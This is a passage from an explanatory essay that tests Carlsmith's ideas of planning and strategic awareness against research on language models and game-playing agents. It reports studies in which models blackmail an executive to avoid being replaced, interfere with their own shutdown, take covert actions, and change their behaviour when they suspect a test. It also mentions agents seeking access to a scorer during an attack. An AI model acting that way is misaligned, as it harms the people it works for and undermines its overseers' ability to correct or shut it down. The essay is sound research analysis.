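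This is close to a small-scale version of what Carlsmith describes, because the model represents a future outcome and chooses words that lead to it. But the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they studied, and they say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their examples as proof that such mechanisms exist and don't claim to know how common they are.

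Other researchers have since set stricter criteria and tested more models. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) counts a model as planning only if some internal feature represents a later word and removing that feature changes both the next word and at least one word in between. A model that anticipates the later word but doesn't prepare for it does not qualify. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used a similar definition to study Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. For example, a model about to write "accountant" should first write "an" instead of "a". Models that planned wrote "an" because they already represented "accountant" internally, and larger models were better at this. When completing couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

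Researchers disagree about how widespread this kind of planning is. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They computed the average difference in a model's activity between lines ending in two different rhymes, then added that difference at a single point near the end of a first line. This generally made the models switch to the other rhyme and affected the words leading up to it. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, also found information about the coming rhyme at the line break in three families of models. But when they intervened on that information, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on it.

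Both sets of results could be right. Maar and colleagues enlarged the difference by 50% and used whichever layer and position had the strongest effect, sometimes the rhyming word itself instead of the line break. Their intervention shows that the models can use such information, but a model might normally just use the rhyming word when it reaches the end of the next line. They also have separate evidence against this explanation, from a test in which they removed the last word from the second lines of couplets and had the model supply it without seeing the first line. The model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the earlier words were already leading towards it.

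These experiments test the planning of words, usually only a few steps ahead. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for plans of action in an agent using GPT-OSS-20B to navigate simple mazes. Rotating or mirroring a maze did not significantly change the agent's performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. They suggest that it may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. An agent that follows a plan in one maze can apparently still act out of habit in another.

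Arghal and colleagues then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the agent's map of the maze and its next moves from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right on the reconstructed map. Some of the agent's mistakes may therefore have come from a poor model of the maze rather than the lack of an objective. After the agent had reasoned, a probe predicted its next move 66% of the time. Before the reasoning, a probe predicted all of the next five moves in 7% of cases. Random guessing would do so in 0.1% of cases, but it is a weak comparison because paths often continue in the same direction.

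It remains unclear whether the agent uses the information that the probes detect, since it could contain that information and still choose its moves by other means. When the researchers altered the activity at a single layer, at the points in the text that the probes read, the agent's choice of moves did not change.

### Memorised routines and single tokens

An evaluator can mistake a learned routine for a plan. Suppose a coding agent repairs a broken website by reinstalling a piece of software, clearing some stored files and restarting the server. The repair works and looks purposeful, but the agent may have learned the steps as a unit if many online guides recommend them in that order.

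To test whether an agent is planning or following a routine, the evaluator can change the situation so that the usual steps would defeat the goal. For instance, the server's disk could be failing, with a clear warning in the logs that the machine won't start again once it is turned off. An agent that has read the warning and is trying to get the website working should copy the data elsewhere before it restarts anything. If it follows the usual steps anyway, it was probably using a routine. One such failure doesn't prove that it never plans, since people also slip into habits in the middle of a plan. An agent might use routines for common faults and plan for unusual ones, so the evaluator should specify the kinds of situation in which it plans.

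Producing text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time does not prevent a language model from planning. People type one character at a time and can still know how a sentence will end. The rhyming experiments give direct evidence that a model can choose one word partly to prepare for another.

A better objection, made by Kambhampati's group in 2024 and quoted by Maar and colleagues, is that a system cannot do principled reasoning on its own if it takes constant time per token. This does limit what a model can work out before it writes the next token, and a search of a million steps may not fit. But a model that writes out its reasoning can use thousands of tokens on a problem, with earlier ones helping to produce later ones, and a scaffold can let it try an idea and read the result. Carlsmith's standard also allows for a system that plans by rough rules of thumb, as people often do.

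### A chatbot and a coding agent

Suppose a shop's website takes eight seconds to load, and the owner asks a chatbot for a plan to make it faster. The chatbot recommends measuring the loading time, compressing the images and storing copies of popular pages. The advice is sensible, but if the images are already small, the chatbot won't discover that unless the owner tells it.

The owner then asks a coding agent, built on the same language model, to get the loading time below two seconds. The agent compresses the images and measures again, but the page still takes 7.5 seconds. It looks for another cause, finds a slow database query and rewrites it, which brings the time down to 1.8 seconds. But the checkout page has stopped working, so the agent undoes part of the change and tries another way.

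| | Chatbot | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome it might be selecting for | A good answer, or the owner's approval | A fast website that still works |
| Response when a step fails | None, unless the owner reports it | It looks for another step |
| Best next test | Change what the answer would bring about | Change what its actions would do |
| Verdict so far | It generated a plan, and its own planning is uncertain | It probably plans, at least in tasks like this |

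We could have predicted most of what the coding agent did by treating it as a planner whose objective was a fast, working website. The example doesn't rule out that the chatbot plans, since a system that can only answer questions may still be a planner.

A good test would change the consequences of the chatbot's answer while leaving the best advice the same. For example, an evaluator could tell the chatbot that the owner will renew a subscription only if the answer recommends a certain hosting company. If the chatbot then recommended that company in case after case, despite having no other reason to, it would seem to be choosing its answers for their effects. Telling the chatbot that the owner can't edit the images would not help much, because any system good at writing plans to suit the circumstances would probably change its advice.

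The difference between the two systems also depends on what the owner does. If the owner follows each piece of advice and reports the result, the chatbot can respond to failures much as the coding agent did. It may then be planning, with the owner carrying out the steps.

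## Judging whether a system is strategically aware

A coding agent can plan well without ever making a plan in which power matters. To count as strategically aware, it would have to plan using a reasonably accurate picture of the effects of gaining and keeping power. Carlsmith's two rough test questions are what would happen if the system had more computing power and what would happen if it tried to stop humans from turning it off. The system should be able to answer both "about as well as humans can".

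### Answering the questions and using the answers

Max, the agent that looks for cheaper suppliers, could answer the first question well by predicting that extra computing power would let it compare more offers at once but wouldn't make the factories reply any faster. A good answer to the second might be that the search would continue for a few hours, until the purchasing manager noticed and closed Max's email account. If Max replied that more computers would make it unstoppable, that answer would be more alarming but worse, because the definition requires accuracy, which includes knowing how little some kinds of power would achieve.

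"About as well as humans can" is vague about which humans, and few people know much about data centres. A reasonably well-informed adult seems a fair comparison. Only the test of advanced capability requires a system to outperform the best humans.

A strategically aware system must also plan with the models it uses to answer questions. Suppose Max answers both questions perfectly and then reads an email announcing that its server will close for good on Friday. If Max still schedules its most important enquiries for the following Monday, its knowledge about being turned off isn't affecting its plans. If it moves the enquiries to Thursday and writes a handover note for the purchasing department, it is using that knowledge.

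In the second case Max cooperates with the shutdown, but its behaviour is still some evidence of strategic awareness. An evaluator who looked only for resistance would miss systems that understand power and behave well.

In Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a review of Carlsmith's draft that includes his replies, Ben Garfinkel imagines a couch potato who plays video games, runs errands and thinks about going to the gym before deciding to stay in. Garfinkel says this person surely qualifies as strategically aware. Carlsmith agrees, but adds that the couch potato would generally do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. The couch potato knows what money can do but finds most ways of getting a lot of it too much trouble.

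An agent has no reason to think of a plan to gain power if it would reject the plan immediately. In 2025 Carlsmith gave the example of someone who goes to fetch a coffee and never considers taking over the world to make sure of getting it. An evaluator therefore needs a task in which some kind of power would be worth seeking, because it is uninformative if a system makes no plan to gain power when power is useless.

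### Three things that people run together

General knowledge about power means knowing, for example, that a company with no competitors can raise its prices, or that a guard who controls the only gate can keep people out. A language model learns much of this from human writing.

Knowledge of one's own situation is a different kind of knowledge, which researchers usually call situational awareness. Max might know that it is a language model in a scaffold, that it depends on a file of notes, and that the purchasing manager can turn it off. Situational awareness often includes knowing whether the current task is a test.

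A system can have either kind of knowledge without the other. A model could recognise every test and still not know what would happen if it controlled a bank. If Max believed it was a human buyer, it could plan to corner the market in steel and accurately predict the effect on its competitors. It would get Carlsmith's second question wrong, because it wouldn't realise that anyone could turn it off. But it could still count as strategically aware, because the definition is about power and the two questions are only a guide.

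A system may know facts about power or about its own situation without using them to choose its actions. To establish that it uses them, an evaluator has to find out whether it would choose different actions if those facts were different.

### How "strategic" became "situational"

Carlsmith's term is closely related to one from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness* describes an agent that has come to understand that it is an AI running on a computer, that it is surrounded by programmers it can model as agents, and that the complicated world outside may matter to its goals.

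Shutdown is the main example there too. Once an agent knows that it can't act after someone turns off its computer, it may by default start looking for ways to prevent shutdown. If it can also model the programmers as having beliefs and goals, it may look for ways to influence their decision. Arbital treats each of these developments as a deadline for solving the corresponding safety problem. The entry describes the algorithms of its day as nowhere near able to reason usefully about the big picture, but that description no longer fits language models.

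In 2022 Ajeya Cotra popularised the term "situational awareness" in an essay about how ordinary training methods might lead to an AI takeover. Cotra's talk *“Situational Awareness” Makes Measuring Safety Tricky* describes a model that knows that it is a model, which company is training it and roughly what its training data are like. It also understands the psychology of the people involved, so it might guess that paid workers are judging its answers. This makes safety hard to measure, because a model that knows how people will judge it may behave differently as a result.

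Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann adopted the term "situational awareness" in a paper the same year. They describe it as skill at working out which knowledge is relevant to the model's own circumstances and applying it when choosing actions. Like Carlsmith's definition, theirs includes using the knowledge as well as having it, but it is less specifically about power.

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, moves further from Carlsmith's meaning. She matches his premise about strategic awareness with the claim that some systems will know that they are AI and be able to tell training from deployment. She says that her claims are not identical to Carlsmith's, and she thinks that situational awareness is plausibly a precondition for successful power-seeking. But her version doesn't mention power or planning. Someone who relied on it could put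 a system in the APS class because it recognises tests, or leave out a planner that understands power but can't tell a test from ordinary use.

### Tests of what models know about themselves

Most measurements are of situational awareness in this narrower sense. Early results were mixed. Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that their models lacked some basic information about themselves and their training. Hadshar reports that a model in a later study answered 85% of the same questions correctly.

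In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) studied an ability that a model might need to recognise a test it had only read about. They trained models on descriptions of fictional chatbots, such as one that always replies in German, without any examples of their replies. They then gave a model one chatbot's name and checked whether it behaved as described. Some models did, but only with particular training set-ups and many rewordings of each description. The experiment showed that a model can act on a fact from its training even when the prompt doesn't repeat it, but not that the models had learned anything about their actual situation.

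*Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine, Chughtai and colleagues, 2024) introduced a broader test, the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. Models have to recognise text that they wrote themselves, predict their own behaviour, tell internal tests from real use, and follow instructions that depend on knowing what they are. All 16 models tested did better than chance. Claude 3 Opus scored highest, though it was far below the human baseline on some tasks. These models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

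Two of the findings are still useful. General knowledge only partly predicted the scores, so the benchmark measures something that an ordinary knowledge test would miss. Models trained to act as assistants also scored higher than they had before that training, although they did no better on general knowledge. Developers tell assistants a lot about what they are, which may be enough to explain the difference.

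*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Needham, Edkins and colleagues, examines one kind of self-knowledge, whether a model can tell that it is being tested. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked models to judge which were tests. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen example of ordinary use. Guessing would score 0.5 on average, and perfect judgement would score 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, while the human baseline was 0.92. Both people and models recognised tests more easily in transcripts of agents at work than in transcripts of chats.

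This is good evidence that the models could tell tests from ordinary use when asked. It doesn't show that they would have done so unprompted, or that it would have affected their behavior.

Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, came closer to measuring use in September 2025. In their paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, they trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly withholding relevant information. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% after the training. But the researchers also found that the models' written reasoning often referred to being tested. Such evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during training.

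Nobody had asked these models whether they were in a test, so the figure is better evidence of their ordinary reasoning than the score from Needham and colleagues. It could still overstate how much the models use this awareness, because a model might write "this may be a test" out of habit and then act as it would have anyway, or understate it, because a model may take account of something it doesn't write down. The researchers therefore looked for a causal effect and found that awareness of being tested made covert behaviour less likely, while unawareness made it more likely.

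So the models were using knowledge of their situation to choose actions, which a benchmark of self-knowledge can't show. But knowing that an examiner is watching is only a small part of knowing about power. The result also makes other experiments harder to interpret, because a system that behaves well in a shutdown test may have recognised that it was being tested.

### The simulated company

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere put 16 models from several developers into simulated companies. In the best-known scenario, a model manages a company's email and has instructions to promote American interests. It learns from the messages that the company is changing its strategy and will replace the model that afternoon, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers recorded how often each model tried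 to blackmail him.

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict with the model's instructions, the models did not misbehave, which shows that they weren't simply blackmailing anyone whose secrets they found.

The simplest explanation combines the three things that people confuse. The system would need to know that someone was about to replace it, that a damaging secret gives leverage over a person, and that it could use that leverage to stay in operation. If those facts led it to choose blackmail, it was using a model of what it could gain from power over another person.

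A less worrying explanation is that the models were completing a story. The scenario contains a threat, a secret and very little else, so a reader could guess what comes next. Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up was artificial and put a lot of important information close together. They say they had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This seems to count against the idea that the models were playing along with an obvious fiction. But the runs were grouped by the model's own statements, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, the model might have been less likely to mention a test when it was already going to blackmail the executive.

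An evaluator could better separate the explanations by changing what the blackmail could achieve while keeping the drama. For example, the messages could make clear that a committee had made the decision and the executive couldn't reverse it. A model planning with an accurate picture of power should then ignore his affair, whereas one following a familiar plot might blackmail him anyway. The evaluator could also reduce the drama while keeping what the blackmail could achieve, by hiding the same facts among thousands of dull emails. If a model still found and used them, the familiar plot would be a weaker explanation.

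Even the story-completing model might count as strategically aware under Carlsmith's predictive standard, if the character it produced reliably used power in situations that no story had prepared it for. The judgement depends on how far the predictions hold when the situation changes.

### The shutdown experiments

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran an experiment that tests something close to Carlsmith's second question. Its researchers gave an AI agent a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the agent received a warning that moving on to the next problem would cause the computer to shut down. The researchers recorded whether the agent interfered with the shutdown.

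In results from July 2025, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. With an added instruction to allow the shutdown, it interfered in 7 of 100.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied the same month in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They examined the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which also interfered, and concluded that the model was trying to follow its instructions. It had been told to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it couldn't do both. When they made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority, the interference disappeared in Gemini and the OpenAI models they tested.

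Palisade's later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, covers more models and clearer instructions. Some models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, still sometimes interfered with shutdown when explicitly told not to, at rates as high as 97% in some cases. The rate depended heavily on wording, including how clear the instruction was and how strongly the prompt suggested self-preservation. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, even though developers normally put their most authoritative instructions there.

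Unclear instructions probably explain much of the original result but not all of the later ones. At least three other explanations remain possible: the agent may be determined to finish the task, it may place some value on continuing to run, or it may have learned in training to clear away anything that interrupts a program. Simple changes to the experiment would help separate these explanations.

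| Change to the experiment | Unclear instructions | Determined to finish the task | Values continuing to run | Routine for clearing interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State plainly that the shutdown takes priority | Interference stops | May continue | May continue | May continue |
| Schedule the shutdown after the last problem | Stops | Stops | Continues | May continue |
| Schedule the shutdown of a computer that the agent doesn't need | Stops | Stops | Stops | May continue |

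The dispute matters more for alignment than for awareness. If Rajamanoharan and Nanda are right, an agent interferes with the shutdown because it thinks its user cares most about the maths problems. It still predicts that it can't solve them once the computer is off, and it acts on that prediction. This is a small piece of strategic awareness, even if the agent is only trying to be helpful and not to survive. Only the last explanation, a routine for clearing interruptions, would remove the evidence of awareness, because such a routine can work without predicting what the shutdown would do.

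The awareness is narrow in either case. An agent can understand that a program will stop its work and still not know who wanted the shutdown or what they would do if the shutdown failed.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a different kind of evidence, because nobody had written a scenario to test whether the agents would seek power. The agents that hoped to learn about the scorer were using knowledge of their own situation, and they treated access, which is a form of power, as a means to something else. But many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help, so it is doubtful whether they represented the results of gaining access with "reasonable accuracy".

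### How wide the awareness has to be

Two reviewers of Carlsmith's draft, David Thorstad and the forecaster Eli Lifland, wanted him to be clearer about strategic awareness, and Thorstad asked specifically about its scope. Carlsmith refers to "different forms of power" in his definition but doesn't specify how many. He says that strategic awareness comes in degrees, so a scale is more useful than a single cutoff.

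| Grade | What the planner's models cover | Example of use in a plan | Strategically aware? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the task itself | AlphaGo chooses a move | No |
| 1 | Control of objects within the task | A warehouse robot reserves an aisle so that other robots won't delay it | No |
| 2 | The system's own resources and operation | A coding agent saves its work before a planned shutdown | Only in part |
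| 3 | The people who control those resources | Max reports its savings early because its manager will then extend the search | Uncertain |
| 4 | Money, law and organisations, about as well as a human | An automated executive buys the suppliers that its competitors depend on | Yes |
| 5 | The same, better than human experts | A planner predicts a government's response to a crisis better than its ministers can | Yes |

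At grade 2, a planner could answer simple versions of both of Carlsmith's questions, but only for events inside its own computer. A human would also consider how other people would react, so a planner needs at least grade 3 to answer the questions as well as a human can. Grade 4 best fits the whole definition, which covers power over people and the real-world environment in general. An evaluator could reasonably accept a strong case at grade 3, as long as they state that they are doing so.

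A system's grade depends on what it uses in its plans. A language model may be able to explain grade 4 matters, such as how governments fall, but if its plans take account only of its own files and memory, it belongs at grade 2. The shutdown experiments require no more than grade 2. The blackmail scenario involves influencing a person, so it would be evidence of grade 3 if the planning explanation is right. Neither tests whether a model can plan with money, law and organisations, as grade 4 requires.

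In his review, Garfinkel suggested defining an APS system as one that can accurately predict that certain actions would probably give it very significant, long-lasting power over its users. This definition is easier to apply because it specifies the kind of power that matters most. Carlsmith objected that it would include systems that generate plans without using their planning abilities to pursue objectives. An evaluator could keep Garfinkel's description of the relevant power and add Carlsmith's requirement that the system use such predictions in its plans.

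A system's awareness may also have gaps. Garfinkel was most concerned about what he called threatening forms of strategic awareness, such as the ability to predict that killing an overseer would prevent the overseer from turning the system off. He thought that engineers who deliberately designed a system's planning might be able to leave these forms out, but that doing so would probably be very difficult. An autonomous weapon, for instance, has to predict which of its actions will kill people, so its designers would have to stop it from applying that knowledge to its overseer.

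So averaging a system's grades across subjects could be misleading. One planner might understand markets and laws as well as any human but be unable to represent its own shutdown, while another might understand little except how to keep its operators from intervening. The second would have much lower grades on most subjects but may be harder to turn off.

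## Applying the tests to deep reinforcement-learning agents

Deep reinforcement learning trains a many-layered neural network by trial and error. Most of the agents in this section play games, and they fail the capability test however well they play, because winning a game brings little power. They are still good cases for practising the tests for agentic planning and strategic awareness, because researchers know the rules of each game, can design new levels, and can record and alter what happens inside the network.

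Carlsmith gave verdicts on several systems in 2021.

| System | Task | Agentic planning | Strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Go | Yes | No |
| AlphaZero | Go, chess and shogi | Yes | Not discussed |
| MuZero | The same games, plus Atari video games | Yes | Not discussed |
| AlphaStar | The strategy game StarCraft | Unclear | Not discussed |
| Self-driving cars | Driving | Yes, as far as he knew | Probably not |

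AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because its models cover only the Go board, and AlphaZero and MuZero lack it for a similar reason. Carlsmith understood self-driving cars to combine route planning, based on a fairly crude model of the world, with short-term predictions of what will happen on the road, though he said he hadn't investigated the matter. A car like this may predict that a lorry is about to pull out, but it has no model of the company that could recall the car. On this description, such a car lacks strategic awareness too, but that conclusion would need rechecking for a car whose planner included a language model.

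AlphaStar carries out complicated, flexible strategies over long games. Carlsmith left open whether it does anything close to representing the long-term consequences of its actions and choosing actions on that basis. Playing well isn't enough to show that it does, because a network might also play well by applying many learned rules.

### How MuZero plans

MuZero is the clearest case of planning, because its designers built the planning in. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes three connected parts. A representation function turns an observation, such as a Go position or an Atari screen, into a set of numbers called a hidden state. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function takes a hidden state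 and estimates which actions are promising and the state's value, meaning how much reward will eventually follow.

With these parts MuZero can try out actions without taking them. It rates a sequence of k actions by adding the predicted rewards to the value of the state at the end:

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏv

Here r₁ to rₖ are the predicted rewards, v is the value of the final state, and γ is a number that can make later rewards count for less. As an invented example, suppose γ is 0.9 and MuZero is comparing two moves in a video game. Moving left earns nothing now but leads to a state with a value of 10, so its rating is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Moving right earns 3 points now but leads to a state with a value of 5, so its rating is lower, at 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5.

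There are far too many sequences to rate them all, so MuZero uses a tree search. It runs 800 simulations for each search in a board game and 50 in an Atari game, concentrating on moves that look promising or have turned out well in earlier simulations. The more simulations pass through a move, the more likely MuZero is to play it.

An evaluator can find every part of Carlsmith's definition in MuZero. The dynamics function is the model of the world, the predicted rewards and values are the criteria for ranking outcomes, and the search chooses the action. But the model is extremely narrow. Its hidden states don't have to match the position on the board, as long as they help predict rewards, values and good moves. Nothing in this training would favour a hidden state that represented the computer MuZero runs on.

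MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. Search mattered less in Atari games, where performance stopped improving at around 100 simulations. MuZero also played these games well with a single simulation, which meant choosing each move from the network's initial estimate alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of search during training. If so, a network might still behave like a planner after its search is removed.

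### Learned planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small walled grid until each box is on a target. Players can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play the game without giving it a simulator or a search algorithm. Their agent is "model-free", meaning it has no separate model of the environment, but it has a memory that carries over from one move to the next. The best version processes each observation three times before moving.

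Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with unfamiliar layouts, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra time. After a billion steps of training, their network solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for an agent designed to simulate the future. Although their network had trained on levels with four boxes, its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When the researchers made it wait a few steps before its first move, its results on harder levels improved by about 5%.

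A large stock of learned rules might produce the same results, so Bush, Chung and colleagues looked inside a network of this design in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. This test is close to Carlsmith's definition.

They began by training probes on the network's activity. For every square on the grid, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. The predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network seemed to build these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same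 time. In some levels it started on an obvious route that wouldn't work, then replaced it with a longer one that would.

Bush and colleagues then edited the plans. They designed levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent would normally take the short one. As it played, they added the pattern for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last of the network's three layers, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts. In levels where the routes were for a box, it pushed the box the long way in 80.6% of attempts. Random patterns of similar size had the same effect in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively.

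This is much better evidence of planning than a high score, because the researchers changed the future the network represented and its behaviour changed to match. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a similar network's plan predicted its actions about 50 steps in advance. A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), analyses the network's individual filters to find out how it builds a plan.

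The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is the weakest, since it comes mainly from examples of the network changing its route. Bush and colleagues also say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a network with a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search, so it had to choose each move in a single pass. Strictly speaking, this version did not learn by trial and error, because its developers trained it to reproduce the results of an earlier model's searches. That makes it a good test of Guez and colleagues' question of whether a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly should count as a planner itself. By Carlsmith's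 predictive standard it should, provided the imitation stays accurate in new situations.

Jenner and colleagues collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. In each puzzle, the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player makes a follow-up move. The researchers suspected that the network stored information about the follow-up at the square where that move would land. To test this, they replaced the network's activity at that square with its activity from a slightly different position. On average, this lowered the odds of the correct first move by enough to cut a 50% probability to 13%. Doing the same at other squares generally had a much smaller effect.

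They also found a path by which this information reached the first move. The network contains about 1.5 million attention values, which control how much information passes from one square to another. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting a single value to zero, the one linking the follow-up's square to the first move's square, was enough to turn a probability of 50% into 18% or less. A probe identified the follow-up move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

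These experiments follow one line of play in each puzzle, so they don't show the network comparing alternatives. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) later reported evidence that the network considers several lines and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

An agent that looks ahead passes the planning test only if the result determines its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move appeared in the network's intermediate layers but a later layer replaced it. The look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quieter move instead. Steering the network's activity away from safe play recovered the correct move in 71.7%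 of the puzzles.

In 97% of these puzzles, the network's own estimate of its chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose, which is evidence against the explanation that it had a more cautious objective. A learned preference for safety seems to have overridden the plan. An evaluator could reasonably say that the network plans in many tactical positions, but that this description predicts its moves less reliably when the best plan begins with a sacrifice.

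### The reward and the objective

The designers of a reinforcement-learning agent choose its reward, but the agent can learn a different objective. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) describes an agent trained to play a video game called CoinRun. The agent started at the left of each level and had to avoid enemies on its way to a coin, which was worth 10 points and was the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent tended to miss it and run to the end of the level.

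This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. During training, reaching the coin always meant reaching the end, so the reward did not favour either goal over the other. More varied training can separate the two goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins wherever they were.

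The first agent may also have had no objective, only a habit of running right. An evaluator could test this with a level where the agent has to go left first to reach the end. An agent trying to reach the end should do so, while one with only the habit would get stuck against a wall.

Langosco and colleagues also trained a network to find cheese in mazes. The cheese was always near the top right-hand corner in training, and in new mazes the network sometimes went to the corner instead of the cheese. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the corner and the cheese. They predicted its choice correctly 82.4% of the time using only three distances, such as how far away the cheese was, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". They concluded that the network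 had more than one goal and that the maze affected which one it pursued.

They then found 11 channels inside the network that tracked the cheese. Each channel is a grid of numbers that corresponds roughly to the maze. Raising a single number in one channel often sent the network to the matching part of the maze, even when the cheese was elsewhere. But the edit didn't always work, and moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network probably had other ways of tracking it.

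Having two goals doesn't disqualify the network, because Carlsmith allows objectives to change with circumstances. But Mini and colleagues located a goal without showing that the network plans. A network might react to the edits in the same way if it turned at each junction towards the place its cheese channels marked, without predicting where any path led.

Alexander Turner gives a general argument against equating reward with objective in *Reward is not the optimization target*. His argument is easier to follow with the formula for a common training method, which Guez and colleagues used for their Sokoban agent. After each action, training changes the network's weights in proportion to:

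(g − v) ∇ log π(a | h)

Here π(a | h) is the probability the network gave to action a after history h, and ∇ log π(a | h) is the direction to change the weights to make that action more likely. The reward that followed is g, and the reward the network had predicted is v. If the network predicted 3 and the reward was 10, training makes the action more likely, with a strength of 7. If the reward was 0, training makes the action less likely, with a strength of 3. The reward therefore determines how the weights change, but the network may never receive it as an input or represent it.

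Turner imagines a person who trains a robot to put away rubbish by pressing a reward button whenever it succeeds. The training strengthens whatever computations led to success, and those are mostly about rubbish. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because it has never chosen actions for the sake of the button. It may even have a reason not to press it, since doing so could train it to care about the button and stop collecting rubbish.

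Turner accepts that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but points out that it selects equally for anything that reliably goes with reward, such as picking up rubbish. He compares this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but gave them many other aims.

This is a good reason not to infer an agent's objective from its reward. However, Turner limits the essay to model-free methods like the one above. A commenter on a later Alignment Forum post, *many arguments for ai x risk are wrong*, objects that tree-search algorithms maximise reward directly, and that AlphaGo-style agents contain one. MuZero's search does add up rewards, but these are predictions that MuZero has learned to make. If MuZero trained on CoinRun and came to predict a reward at the end of the level instead of at the coin, its search could find an excellent route to the end of the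 level even when the coin was somewhere else.

### Gathering resources without strategic awareness

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents could reach at most grade 1 on the scale of strategic awareness, which is control of objects within the task. The hiders learned to lock away ramps before the seekers could use them, which resembles small-scale power-seeking. But the agents could not reach a higher grade because the game contained only the players and the objects around them, and nothing that represented the trainers or the computer that ran it.

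Even grade 1 requires planning, and the hiders may not have been planning. Some would have moved a ramp by chance in early games. If that kept them hidden longer, training would have made moving ramps more likely, and after enough games they would do it regularly without having to predict what a seeker might do with a ramp. An evaluator could test this by adding a ramp visibly too short to get over any wall. Hiders that still locked it away would probably be following a habit.

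The Sokoban network gathers a different resource, extra time to compute. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it does this by "pacing" in cycles at the start of a level, and that its training encouraged the behavior. Pacing doesn't show that the network has strategic awareness, even though one of Carlsmith's questions for it is about having more computing power. Training would have strengthened the pacing because it helped to solve levels, whether or not the network represented why it helped.

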